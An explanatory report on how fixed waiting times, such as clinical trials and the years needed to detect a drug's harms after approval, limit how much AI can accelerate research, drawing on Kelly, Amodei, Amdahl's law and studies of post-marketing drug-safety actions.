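# How real-world feedback delays could limit AI-accelerated progress

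## What is a feedback delay, and why might it limit what AI can speed up?

A feedback delay is the time between doing something and seeing its result. A programmer who changes a line of code sees the effect in seconds, while a forester who plants a new variety of oak waits decades to learn how it grows. AI systems now do much of the thinking, designing and analysing in research far faster than people, but they do not make the oak grow faster. How much AI can accelerate progress therefore depends partly on how much of a project is spent waiting for something outside the computer to happen. Medicine offers the best measurements of such waiting, because regulators record when a drug went on sale and when they warned the public about a harm.

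AI can now design a candidate molecule very quickly. In *Citrini Therapeutics*, Citrini (2026) describes how an investment research firm asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to design new proteins one day and had a set ready for laboratory testing the next morning. Insilico Medicine then needed only four months to take its AI-designed painkiller, ISM9528, from nomination as a candidate to a first human dose in late October 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026), the only volunteer, the company's chief executive, took three rising doses over nine days, and staff drew his blood 32 times to follow the drug through his body. A trial this short can measure how long the drug stays in the blood (its half-life was nine hours), but whether it relieves pain is still unknown. Nobody can observe its effects ten years after the first dose until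 the autumn of 2036, however quickly AI designs the next molecule.

Those ten years are a fixed wait, the part of a project's duration that more intelligence, labour or computing cannot shorten, given the question asked and the methods available. The rest is compressible time, which AI or other resources can shorten. The length of the fixed wait depends heavily on the question. For the same drug and the same patients, "Does this dose injure the liver within a month?" has a fixed wait of a month.

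Latency, a related term, is the time between an exposure and the first appearance of the harm it causes. Suppose a drug begins to damage hearts after three years of use, and doctors establish the link after eight. The latency is three years and the feedback delay is eight. Better records and quicker analysis might shorten the five years in between, but they would not shorten the latency.

### What happens before and after a drug goes on sale

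The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. FDA's *For Patients* lists five steps: laboratory research, preclinical tests that include animals, clinical trials in people, FDA review, and safety monitoring after approval. Before testing the drug in people, the developer submits its animal data and study plans to FDA, which has 30 days to review them. The trials then run in three phases. In the table below, the early development figure comes from Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, and the trial figures come from FDA's *Step 3*.

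| Stage | People | Typical length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | None | 2 to 6.5 years | Chemical properties; safety and effects in living organisms |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable doses and acute side effects |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether patients benefit; most of the safety data |

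Most drug candidates fail in clinical trials. About 70% pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred that enter trials pass all three. Many projects therefore have to wait for trial results more than once.

FDA's *Step 5* acknowledges that it is impossible to have complete safety information when a product is approved, and that the true picture develops over its months and years on the market. Regulators call monitoring during this period post-marketing surveillance.

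Trials miss some harms because they include too few people, and others because they end too soon. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline drawn up for the United States, the European Union and Japan and issued by FDA, sets the standard for drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. About 1,500 people should have taken the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

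Trials of that size can miss rare harms. If a drug harms a share *p* of the people who take it, the chance that a group of *n* people shows no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one person in 1,000, a group of 1,500 has a 22% chance of showing no cases. For one in 10,000, the chance is 86%. Even if one or two cases appeared, they would be hard to distinguish from illness that would have occurred anyway. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000. By the same formula, if none of the 100 people who take the drug for a year suffers a particular serious harm, the drug could still cause that harm in up to 3% of users, or 30,000 people in a million.

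A one-year trial will miss a harm that begins in the second year of use, whether the trial has 100 participants or 100,000. The guideline is based on evidence that most harms first appear within a few months, but it also notes a concern that some serious ones may appear only after six months.

In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people companies had studied for each of 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Across all the medicines, the median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, probably in part because medicines for rare diseases and for narrowly selected patients tend to come with less data. With 900 people, the chance of seeing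 no case of a harm that affects one in 1,000 people rises to 41%.

AI-designed drugs have barely reached this stage. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists none with full FDA approval as of October 2026. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet-backed AI drug-design company, was still preparing its first candidates for trials when it announced $5 billion in new funding in November 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

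### The case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a general argument about such delays in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He criticized a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for advanced nanotechnology two days later. He used the word "thinkism" for the assumption behind this scenario, that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thinking alone.

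The argument is that nobody yet has the data needed to understand ageing or cure cancer, and that thinking alone won't produce it, so someone has to run experiments. Experiments on living things take calendar time because cells and bodies work at their own pace. Kelly argues that replacing the organism with a computer simulation doesn't remove this delay, because a simulation is useful only if it is accurate, and researchers can establish its accuracy only by comparing it with the real organism, at the organism's speed. A simulated patient can age thirty years in a minute, but checking the prediction for year thirty requires data from people followed for thirty years.

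Kelly accepts that AI will speed science up, perhaps significantly. Kelly's argument supports a minimum duration for certain discoveries, but it doesn't establish how long that minimum is, so the premises don't fully support the conclusion that readers can "relax" about a sudden transformation. The point about simulations is also somewhat weaker because researchers can already check a model against records of people who took similar drugs decades ago, though they can't do this for a drug unlike anything in the records.

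*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways around the limit: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. Its most concrete example is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds simultaneously. It also suggests that a sufficiently intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what others would need a thousand to learn. Most of these approaches save time by reducing the number of experiments or the wait to run them, but they don't shorten each experiment. The reply's only idea for running biology itself faster is speculative, using artificial chemical networks that imitate a cell at higher speed. It concedes that physical experiments would still have to verify the models.

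Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the matter in economic terms. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much additional intelligence helps when something else is in short supply, and names five things that might be:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
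- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that vastly more computing power predicts only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans, among them laws, habits, and the requirements on clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation needs.

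Of the limiting factors Amodei lists, the speed of the outside world is the closest to a feedback delay. He thinks that because of it, a project such as curing a cancer may take some minimum time that more intelligence cannot reduce.

He adds a point missing from Kelly's essay, which is that limits that are hard in the short run may soften later because intelligence can be used to find ways around them. Researchers might invent a cell culture that answers a question for which they now need live animals, or build the larger accelerator that supplies the missing data. He also argues that much of the apparent slowness in biology didn't come from waiting for experiments. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a component of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay came from nobody having the idea rather than from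 a slow experiment, and AI could help produce such ideas sooner.

This reasoning leads Amodei to guess that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He also predicts that the human lifespan will double in that period, but acknowledges in a footnote that the treatment might exist by then and it might still be too early to know that it works. Kelly and Amodei therefore agree that there is a minimum delay, but disagree about how long it is and how long it will stay at that level.

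### How much a fixed wait costs

The effect of a fixed wait on a whole project follows from one line of arithmetic:

*new duration = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed wait*

As the speed-up grows, the compressible part shrinks towards nothing and the fixed wait remains. The most that any amount of intelligence can achieve is therefore:

*largest possible speed-up = original duration ÷ fixed wait*

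Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If part of a program must run step by step, that part limits how much adding processors can speed up the program.

Take an invented project that lasts ten years, of which two are a fixed wait and eight are compressible.

| Speed-up of the compressible part | New duration | Whole project is faster by | Share of time spent waiting |
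|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | – | 20% |
| 2 times | 6 years | 1.7 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 2.08 years | 4.8 times | 96% |
| Infinite | 2 years | 5 times | 100% |

Going from thinking ten times faster to thinking infinitely fast saves less than ten months. The wait seemed like a minor part of the project at first, but it takes up most of the time after a tenfold speed-up, so shortening it becomes a higher priority. With the tenfold speed-up and half the wait, the project takes 1.8 years, less than it would with infinitely fast thinking and the full wait.

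According to figures from Merck Manuals, early development takes 2 to 6.5 years, and the three trial phases then take 1.5, 2 and 3.5 years, or seven in total. If AI reduced early development to nothing and the trials took as long as they do now, drugs would reach the end of phase 3 roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times faster. This estimate is too pessimistic because it treats all the trial time as fixed, when some of it goes to recruitment and paperwork, which could be shortened.

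Most projects also need several attempts, and the waits add up when each attempt depends on the results of the last. Suppose a treatment takes four rounds of testing, each with a two-year wait before the results show what to change. The waiting takes eight years, even if the redesign between rounds is instantaneous. Tests that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the total wait is only as long as the longest one. Four unrelated treatments with two-year waits could all have results after two years.

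AI could help in both situations, in different ways. Choosing better experiments might cut four rounds to two, and the wait from eight years to four. Cheap design might also let researchers test all their best guesses at once, but they would need more participants and would have to make those guesses without earlier results. Amodei expects that some number of rounds will remain unavoidable, with "massive parallelism" on top. Researchers could then make progress on hundreds of diseases in the same two years, producing far more knowledge per year, but a patient waiting for one particular answer would get it no sooner.

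### What "irreducible" can mean

How large the fixed wait is depends on what people mean when they call a delay irreducible, and the word covers three situations.

Sometimes physics or biology sets the delay. Observing a drug's effects on people after ten years of use takes ten years by definition, and bacteria in a culture don't divide faster when the scientist studying them is more intelligent.

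Other delays come from the limits of present methods. An animal study, for example, may take months only because no faster test is reliable, and a better measurement could remove that wait. Amodei's hope of getting around obstacles mostly concerns delays of this kind, though nobody can say in advance which of them will prove avoidable.

Other delays exist because of a rule or a habit, such as the FDA's 30 days for reviewing a proposed trial. Under the 1995 guideline, the United States and Japan want twelve-month treatment data before approval, while the European Union may accept it afterwards, even though the biology is the same in all three places. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline gave no rationale or calculation for its thresholds and that nobody has updated them since, so the numbers may reflect custom as much as need. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of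 New Medicines*, an earlier analysis of European approvals, found that the number of people studied had grown only marginally since the late 1980s, when the median for successful British applications was 1,480.

A legislature or regulator could abolish a delay of this last kind in a day, but the rule often exists because a biological process takes time. The guideline calls for a year of data because some harms may not begin until after six months. Dropping the requirement would bring the drug to patients earlier, but those harms would take just as long to appear, and far more people would be taking the drug when they did.

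## How long does it take to learn that an approved drug causes harm?

The answer depends on which event counts as learning of the harm. The FDA and Health Canada both approved the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib in 1999. Clinicians published the first report of its dangers to the heart in 2001 (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020, *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*). In Canada, the first serious safety warning came in April 2002, 907 days after approval, and the drug was withdrawn from the market in September 2004, after 1,802 days (Lexchin, 2014, *How safe are new drugs?*). The feedback delay was therefore about two years to the first report, two and a half to the warning and five to the withdrawal. In 2003, the year after the warning, rofecoxib was still the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada.

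Researchers have measured these delays across hundreds of drugs. Some studies follow every drug approved in a given period, which shows how often and how soon regulators act. Others start with drugs already known to be harmful and trace their histories back. These studies can show how long a harm took to discover, but not what share of drugs turn out to be harmful.

### Following new drugs forward from approval

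*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) found that 56 of the 548 drugs with new active ingredients that FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, or 10.2%, gained a new boxed warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons. A boxed warning is the most serious kind that FDA puts on a drug label. Forty-five drugs gained at least one new boxed warning and 16 were withdrawn, five of them after a boxed warning. The researchers searched for boxed warnings in 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, and counted only those that were missing when the drug first appeared.

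Yet they put the chance of such an event over 25 years at 20%, about twice the share they observed. The difference comes from what statisticians call censoring. A drug approved in 1998 had been on sale for about two years when the study ended, so a clean record meant very little, while a drug approved in 1975 had been on sale for 25. Dividing 56 by 548 treats the two records as equally informative. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Lasser and colleagues used, avoids this by asking at each point in time what share of the drugs *still under observation* have an event, and then multiplying the shares that escape:

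*chance of no event = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …*

Here *n* is the number of drugs under observation at each step and *d* is the number that have an event. In an invented group of 100 drugs, ten gain a warning in their first five years. Half of the other 90 are too new to have further follow-up, and nine of the remaining 45 gain a warning in years five to ten. A simple count gives 19%, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

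The method assumes that newer drugs will have late events as often as older ones did. Its estimates for the last years of the period also rest on few drugs, since only those from the 1970s had been on sale for close to 25 years. The FDA objected at the time that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

Half of the label changes and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two. Many people can still take a drug in two years. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years.

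Lasser and other researchers later extended the list to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reported that 114 of them gained boxed warnings and 32 left the market, and that half of the boxed warnings appeared after a drug had been on sale for 12 years. The figure rose from seven years to 12 partly because the earlier one included withdrawals, which tend to come early. The older drugs had also had another decade to receive late warnings, and a median of this kind tends to grow with longer follow-up.

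Two newer cohorts use a wider definition of a safety event. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs to February 2017. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications, which FDA issues to alert doctors and the public to a new risk. They found 123 events affecting 71 drugs (32.0%). The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, with the middle half of the delays between 2.5 and 6.0 years. The share is higher than in Lasser's cohort partly because of the wider definition. Safety communications made up 59 of the 123 events, and only three were withdrawals.

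*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers all 560 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and follows them to the end of 2024. FDA took safety-related action on 130 of them (23.2%) during a median follow-up of 12.1 years. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, 14.5% of the drugs gained a boxed warning, 13.8% were the subject of a safety communication and 1.4% left the market for safety reasons, with some drugs in more than one category.

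The larger cohort includes the years that Downing and colleagues studied, so the two results are not independent. If both teams counted affected drugs the same way, at least 71 of the 130 belong to the older group. That leaves at most 59 among the 338 or so approved since 2011, about 17%. The newer drugs might be safer, but there has also been less time for problems to emerge, and the raw percentages don't show how much each factor matters.

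### Did FDA get faster after 2007?

Doernberg and colleagues examined whether the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 had shortened the delay. The act let the FDA require companies to run safety studies after approval and to change their labels, and it strengthened post-marketing surveillance. The researchers compared the 164 drugs approved before 25 March 2008 with the 396 approved after it.

Across the whole follow-up, the study found no statistically significant difference in the time to FDA's first action. After adjustment for the type of drug and how FDA had approved it, the time ratio was 0.40, meaning that the newer drugs took 40% as long to reach a first action. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.07, which is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to a 7% increase. The result is too imprecise to be more than weak evidence that the law had no effect. A simpler comparison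 suggests slower action on the newer drugs, since FDA acted within five years on 14.4% of them and 20.7% of the older ones, but that difference also fell just short of significance. The law's effect is also harder to detect because a drug approved in 2006 spent most of its follow-up under the new powers too.

Among the 91 drugs on which the FDA acted within five years of approval, the median time to first action did fall significantly, from 3.1 years to 1.8.

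The five-year window puts old and new drugs on the same footing, because every drug approved by the end of 2019 had five full years of follow-up by the end of 2024. But the median then excludes anything that happens later. Suppose six drugs draw their first actions after 1, 2, 3, 8, 12 and 15 years. The median for all six is 5.5 years, but the median within the five-year window is two, and it would still be two if the last three actions came a decade later. In the actual cohort, 39 of the 130 affected drugs drew their first action after year five, so the comparison leaves them out. The fall from 3.1 to 1.8 years is therefore not evidence that FDA now learns sooner about harms that take ten years to appear.

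The median could have fallen because early actions came earlier or because there were fewer actions towards the end of the window, and the published quartiles suggest some of each. By the end of the second year, FDA had acted on roughly 5% of the older drugs and at least 7% of the newer ones, which fits a faster response. But about 10% of the older drugs had a first action between 3.1 and 5 years, compared with fewer than 4% of the newer drugs in the longer period between 2.5 and 5 years. It isn't clear whether the newer drugs had fewer harms to find in those years or FDA had yet to find them.

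According to AJMC, Doernberg and colleagues think the earlier actions show that the new powers worked, but they warn that their study was not designed to establish cause and effect. The law could plausibly have led to earlier action because it set deadlines for negotiating label changes with companies and let FDA impose a change if the talks failed, which it previously could not do.

### Looking back from harmful drugs

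Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified medicines that had been withdrawn in at least one country, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They recorded the dates of each medicine's launch, the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal in any country. This splits the delay into the time before the first report and the time after it, which isn't possible with the American cohorts. For the 286 products launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to first report, three years from first report to first withdrawal, and ten years from launch to first withdrawal. (Medians of separate intervals need not add up.) For 31% of these products, the first report was published at least five years after launch.

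The time from a drug's launch to the first report of harm has shortened over the decades, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring and reporting. Some of the trend is probably an artefact of their study design. A drug launched in 2005 could enter their list only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, while one launched in 1965 could enter after 45, so recent launches on the list would show short delays even if monitoring had not improved. The time from first report to withdrawal showed no consistent improvement among drugs launched after 1960. However, the researchers note that more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the full set.

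Lexchin's Canadian study, the source of the rofecoxib dates, followed the full cohort of 528 new drugs that Health Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, but it timed only withdrawals. By October 2013, 22 of the drugs had left the market, after a median of 1,271 days, or three and a half years. The antipsychotic remoxipride lasted 231 days, while synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone medicine, lasted 7,750 days, more than 21 years, before it was withdrawn over its link to cancer. Eleven of the 22 received a serious warning first, typically about eleven months before they left the market.

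The Canadian figure of three and a half years and the worldwide figure of ten years differ mostly because the studies cover different periods. When Onakpoya and colleagues limited their data to 1990 to 2009, their median fell to three years, because a twenty-year period can't include a delay of forty years.

Bennett and colleagues studied 20 very serious reactions to 15 drugs and one device, and found that the median time from approval to the first published report was 7.5 years. The middle half of the delays ran from three to 13 years. Clinicians took 29 years to report lasting neuropsychiatric damage from the antibiotic levofloxacin, and 62 years passed before a study tied phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient of cold and diet pills, to strokes. The researchers belong to the Southern Network on Adverse Reactions (SONAR), an American group that investigates drug harms, and they asked colleagues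 for cases in which a practising clinician had exposed the reaction. They kept only products that had sales above $1 billion and whose removal from the market an FDA advisory committee had discussed.

These cases are a poor guide to the average drug because they did not come from a systematic search, and two anaemia drugs, epoetin and darbepoetin, account for seven of the 20 reactions. Only the delay up to the first report is safe to use, because the paper is inconsistent about how long warnings took to follow that report. Its abstract gives a median of 7.5 years, but its detailed results place ten of the 13 warnings in the same year as the report or the year after.

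| Study | Products | Event timed | Share affected | Median time from approval or launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 approved in the US, 1975–1999 | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% observed; 20% estimated over 25 years | 7 years; withdrawals alone, 2 years |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved in the US, 2001–2010 | Boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication | 32.0% | 4.2 years |
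| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 approved in the US, 2001–2019 | Boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication | 23.2% | Actions within 5 years only: 3.1 years before the 2007 law, 1.8 after |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | 462 withdrawn in at least one country | First report of harm; first withdrawal | All, by design | Launched after 1960: 4 years to report, 10 to withdrawal |
| Lexchin | 528 approved in Canada, 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% | 3.5 years |
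| Bennett and colleagues | 15 drugs and one device, with 20 very serious reactions | First published report of harm | All, by design | 7.5 years |

### Official dates and actual harm

None of these studies gives the date of the first injury. Onakpoya and colleagues come closest by using the date of the first published report, but they say they have no information on how much earlier the first patient was harmed. Every figure in the table therefore combines the time the harm took to appear with the time doctors took to notice it and, in most rows, the time regulators or companies took to act, so the seven-year and ten-year medians do not measure a fixed delay.

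The date of a drug warning can depend partly on paperwork. Lasser and colleagues found that three beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, received the same boxed warning about the danger of stopping suddenly in different years: timolol in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987. Three other beta-blockers had no such warning. Presumably the harm did not take four years longer to appear with atenolol than with timolol. Withdrawals also vary by country. Of the 462 products that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide.

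Researchers sometimes knew of the danger before a drug was approved. Lasser and colleagues cite alosetron, a bowel drug that the FDA approved after reports that it could cut off the blood supply to the colon. It later left the market for that reason. In Canada, valdecoxib and sitaxsentan each drew a serious warning 20 days after approval, which led Lexchin to ask whether Health Canada had really been unaware of the problem. Such intervals reflect when regulators chose to act more than when the harm was discovered. Regulators can also act on a harm that later research does not confirm. Bennett and colleagues found follow-up studies for 14 of the 20 drug reactions they studied, and these confirmed the original finding in every case except the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, where a later trial did not confirm the reported cardiovascular deaths.

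How common post-approval harm appears depends largely on which events researchers count. Withdrawals affect only a few per cent of drugs, and *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that they are a poor measure of safety because they are rare and factors other than safety can influence them. Adding boxed warnings brings the share to between 10% and 27%, depending on the study and the length of follow-up. Adding safety communications as well brings it to 23% in Doernberg's cohort and 32% in Downing's. Most drugs are affected if every safety-related label change counts. *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities* (Pinnow, 2016) found at least one such change for 202 of 278 drugs (72.7%) approved from late 2002 to 2014, but a serious one for only 35.

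All these counts leave out harms that nobody has discovered. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten adverse reactions reaches MedWatch, FDA's voluntary reporting system. A drug with no official action against it may be safe, or it may be causing an illness so common that no doctor suspects the drug. A median delay also covers only discovered harms, and the slowest harms to emerge are the most likely to be missing. The median over every serious harm that a set of drugs will ever cause is therefore probably longer than the published one, though nobody can say by how much.

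### Which drugs draw more or earlier action?

The FDA has several faster routes for drugs that treat serious conditions. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. Fast track and breakthrough therapy designations are meant to speed up development and review. Drugs that take these routes are generally subject to more safety actions, or earlier ones.

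Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval as among others, after adjusting for other characteristics. Among drugs in Doernberg's cohort approved after October 2013, when breakthrough designation already existed, those with that designation reached a first safety action in about a tenth of the time that others took, and fast-track drugs in about a fifth. This analysis covered only 260 drugs, and the confidence interval for breakthrough drugs runs from 3% to 32% of the time others took, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a separate cohort of 382 drugs, in which those with expedited approval averaged 0.94 safety-related label changes per year, compared with 0.68 for those with standard approval.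 Changes to the most serious sections of the label were 48% more frequent in the expedited group.

Pinnow's results are weaker. Accelerated approval was again associated with more safety changes, by a factor of about 1.6, but the increase for fast-track drugs could have been due to chance, and the other routes showed no increase.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up FDA's reviews. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the act, with up to 16 years of follow-up. Of every 100 drugs approved after the act, 26.7 gained a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The study could not establish that faster review caused the difference.

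The evidence that faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through is mixed. Downing and colleagues found nearly twice as many safety events among drugs that FDA approved close to its regulatory deadline, which fits that explanation. But they found fewer than half as many events among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, and Doernberg and colleagues found earlier safety actions after reviews of more than 400 days. If speed alone were to blame, these last two results should be reversed. Reviewers may clear easy cases quickly and spend longer on drugs that already worry them, so review time may partly reflect how risky a drug looked to begin with. Expedited drugs also tend to treat grave illnesses, for which doctors and patients accept more toxic medicines.

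A third possibility is that people look harder at these drugs. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. FDA took safety action on 36 of them, the first after a median of 2.2 years. It acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose conditions for accelerated approval included safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39. FDA may have asked for the analyses because it already had doubts, so the comparison can't prove that looking harder finds more problems. Doernberg and colleagues found a similar pattern across all kinds of drug. When FDA required a safety study at approval, the first action came in about a third of the time it took otherwise.

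Limited evidence at approval probably contributes as well. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compared early and updated reports of the same cancer trials and found that the data available at approval systematically understated how much more toxic a drug was than the comparison treatment. Imprecision alone would not explain errors that consistently run in one direction.

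Cancer drugs also show how much the choice of event matters. Mooghali and colleagues counted every new warning and found at least one for 69% of their 52 drugs, but only six drugs gained a boxed warning and two left the market. Downing and colleagues ignored lesser label changes, and in their cohort drugs for cancer and blood diseases had the fewest events of any field. Fricker, reporting on that study for the website ecancer, writes that 21.4% of those drugs had an event, compared with 60% of psychiatric drugs. The largest difference Downing and colleagues found was for psychiatric drugs, which after adjustment had almost four times as many events as the comparison group.

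The evidence on biologics, which are medicines such as antibodies made in living cells, is harder to reconcile. Downing and colleagues found about twice as many safety events among biologics as among conventional drugs. Doernberg and colleagues, looking at drugs approved after October 2013, found that conventional small-molecule drugs reached a first safety action in about a quarter of the time biologics took. The first study measured how often events occurred and the second measured time to first action, in drugs from different years, so neither result justifies a general rule about which type is safer.

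Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first action in Doernberg's analysis. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that only eight of 214 had gained a new boxed warning after a median of 6.7 years. Few people take an orphan drug, whether in trials or after approval. If a drug harms one user in 1,000, five million users will produce about 5,000 cases, while 2,000 users will produce about two. Doernberg and colleagues interpret the long delay as a sign of how hard it is to detect harms in small groups of patients. Given these numbers, that is more cautious than treating the delay and the few warnings as evidence that orphan drugs are safe.

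## How much of that delay could more data and faster analysis remove?

Before a drug's label lists a harm, enough people have to take the drug, some of them have to fall ill because of it, somebody has to record or report the illness, analysts have to notice that there are more cases than expected, and a regulator has to act. More data and faster analysis could shorten most of these steps, but not the time between taking the drug and falling ill.

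| Step | What sets its length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people take the drug | How quickly doctors prescribe it; how rare the harm is | Pooling records from more hospitals and countries |
| The harm occurs | Biology | Nothing, for a given harm |
| Someone records or reports it | Whether anyone suspects the drug | Searching health records automatically, including with AI |
| Analysts find the pattern | Access to data, chance, and differences between patients | AI, other software and better study designs |
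| Regulators act | Disputes over evidence, negotiation, law | Faster reviews, perhaps with AI; different rules |

### How many people, and for how long?

The easiest harms to find are those whose risk starts with the first dose and then stays constant. For these:

*expected cases = people × yearly rate × years*

When a harm strikes users at a steady yearly rate, following more people shortens the wait to detect it. Person-time is the number of people multiplied by the years each is followed, so 1,000 people followed for ten years and 10,000 people followed for one year both supply 10,000 person-years. If the harm strikes one user in 1,000 each year, either group should produce about ten cases.

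Sometimes no cases appear at all. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a study that finds no cases still leaves a risk of up to about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a trial that gives 20,000 people a vaccine and sees no cases of some illness can't rule out a risk of 150 per million.

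Heart attacks need a different calculation, because many people have them without taking the drug. Analysts have to show that users have more of them than non-users. With two groups of equal size, the total number of events they need is roughly:

*events needed = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (ln RR)²*

RR is the rate ratio, the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users. z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the analysts accept (1.96 for the usual 5% significance level), and z₂ depends on the chance they want of detecting a real effect (1.28 for a 90% chance, or "90% power").

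Suppose 1% of non-users have a heart attack each year and the drug raises that rate by half, to 1.5%. The formula gives 4 × 3.24² ÷ 0.405², or about 256 events. The average rate across the two groups is 1.25% a year, so it takes about 20,500 person-years to observe that many events. The table repeats the calculation for other rate ratios.

| Rate ratio | Events needed | Person-years | Time with 10,000 people | Time with a million people |
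|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 5,900 | 7 months | 2 days |
| 1.5 | 256 | 20,500 | 2 years | About a week |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 115,000 | 11.5 years | 6 weeks |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 441,000 | 44 years | 5 months |

The last column assumes that half a million people are already taking the drug on the first day and that every heart attack enters the records immediately, neither of which is true of a new drug. The size of a database also matters less than the number of people in it who take the drug. One European network held the records of 30 million people, but *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reports only about 5,600 person-years of rofecoxib use in it during 2000.

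### COVID-19 vaccines: millions of people within weeks

Mass vaccination comes closest to the table's last column. FDA authorised the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) vaccine on 27 February 2021, and 45 days later, on 13 April, FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) attributes the pause to six cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low blood platelets, out of more than 6.8 million doses.

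*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate of 7.0 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 430,000 such women for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A man in the vaccine's phase 3 trial did develop the condition, but a single case is hard to interpret. Symptoms typically began eight days after the injection, so latency accounts for little of the 45 days.

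Six cases were probably enough to prompt the pause because the combination of clots and low platelets is unusual and doctors in Europe had just described it after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Those six were a small part of the eventual total. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* lists 54 cases of the wider clotting syndrome by the end of August, 39 of them in people vaccinated before the pause. Some of the 39 had presumably not yet fallen ill on 13 April, and others were ill but had not been counted.

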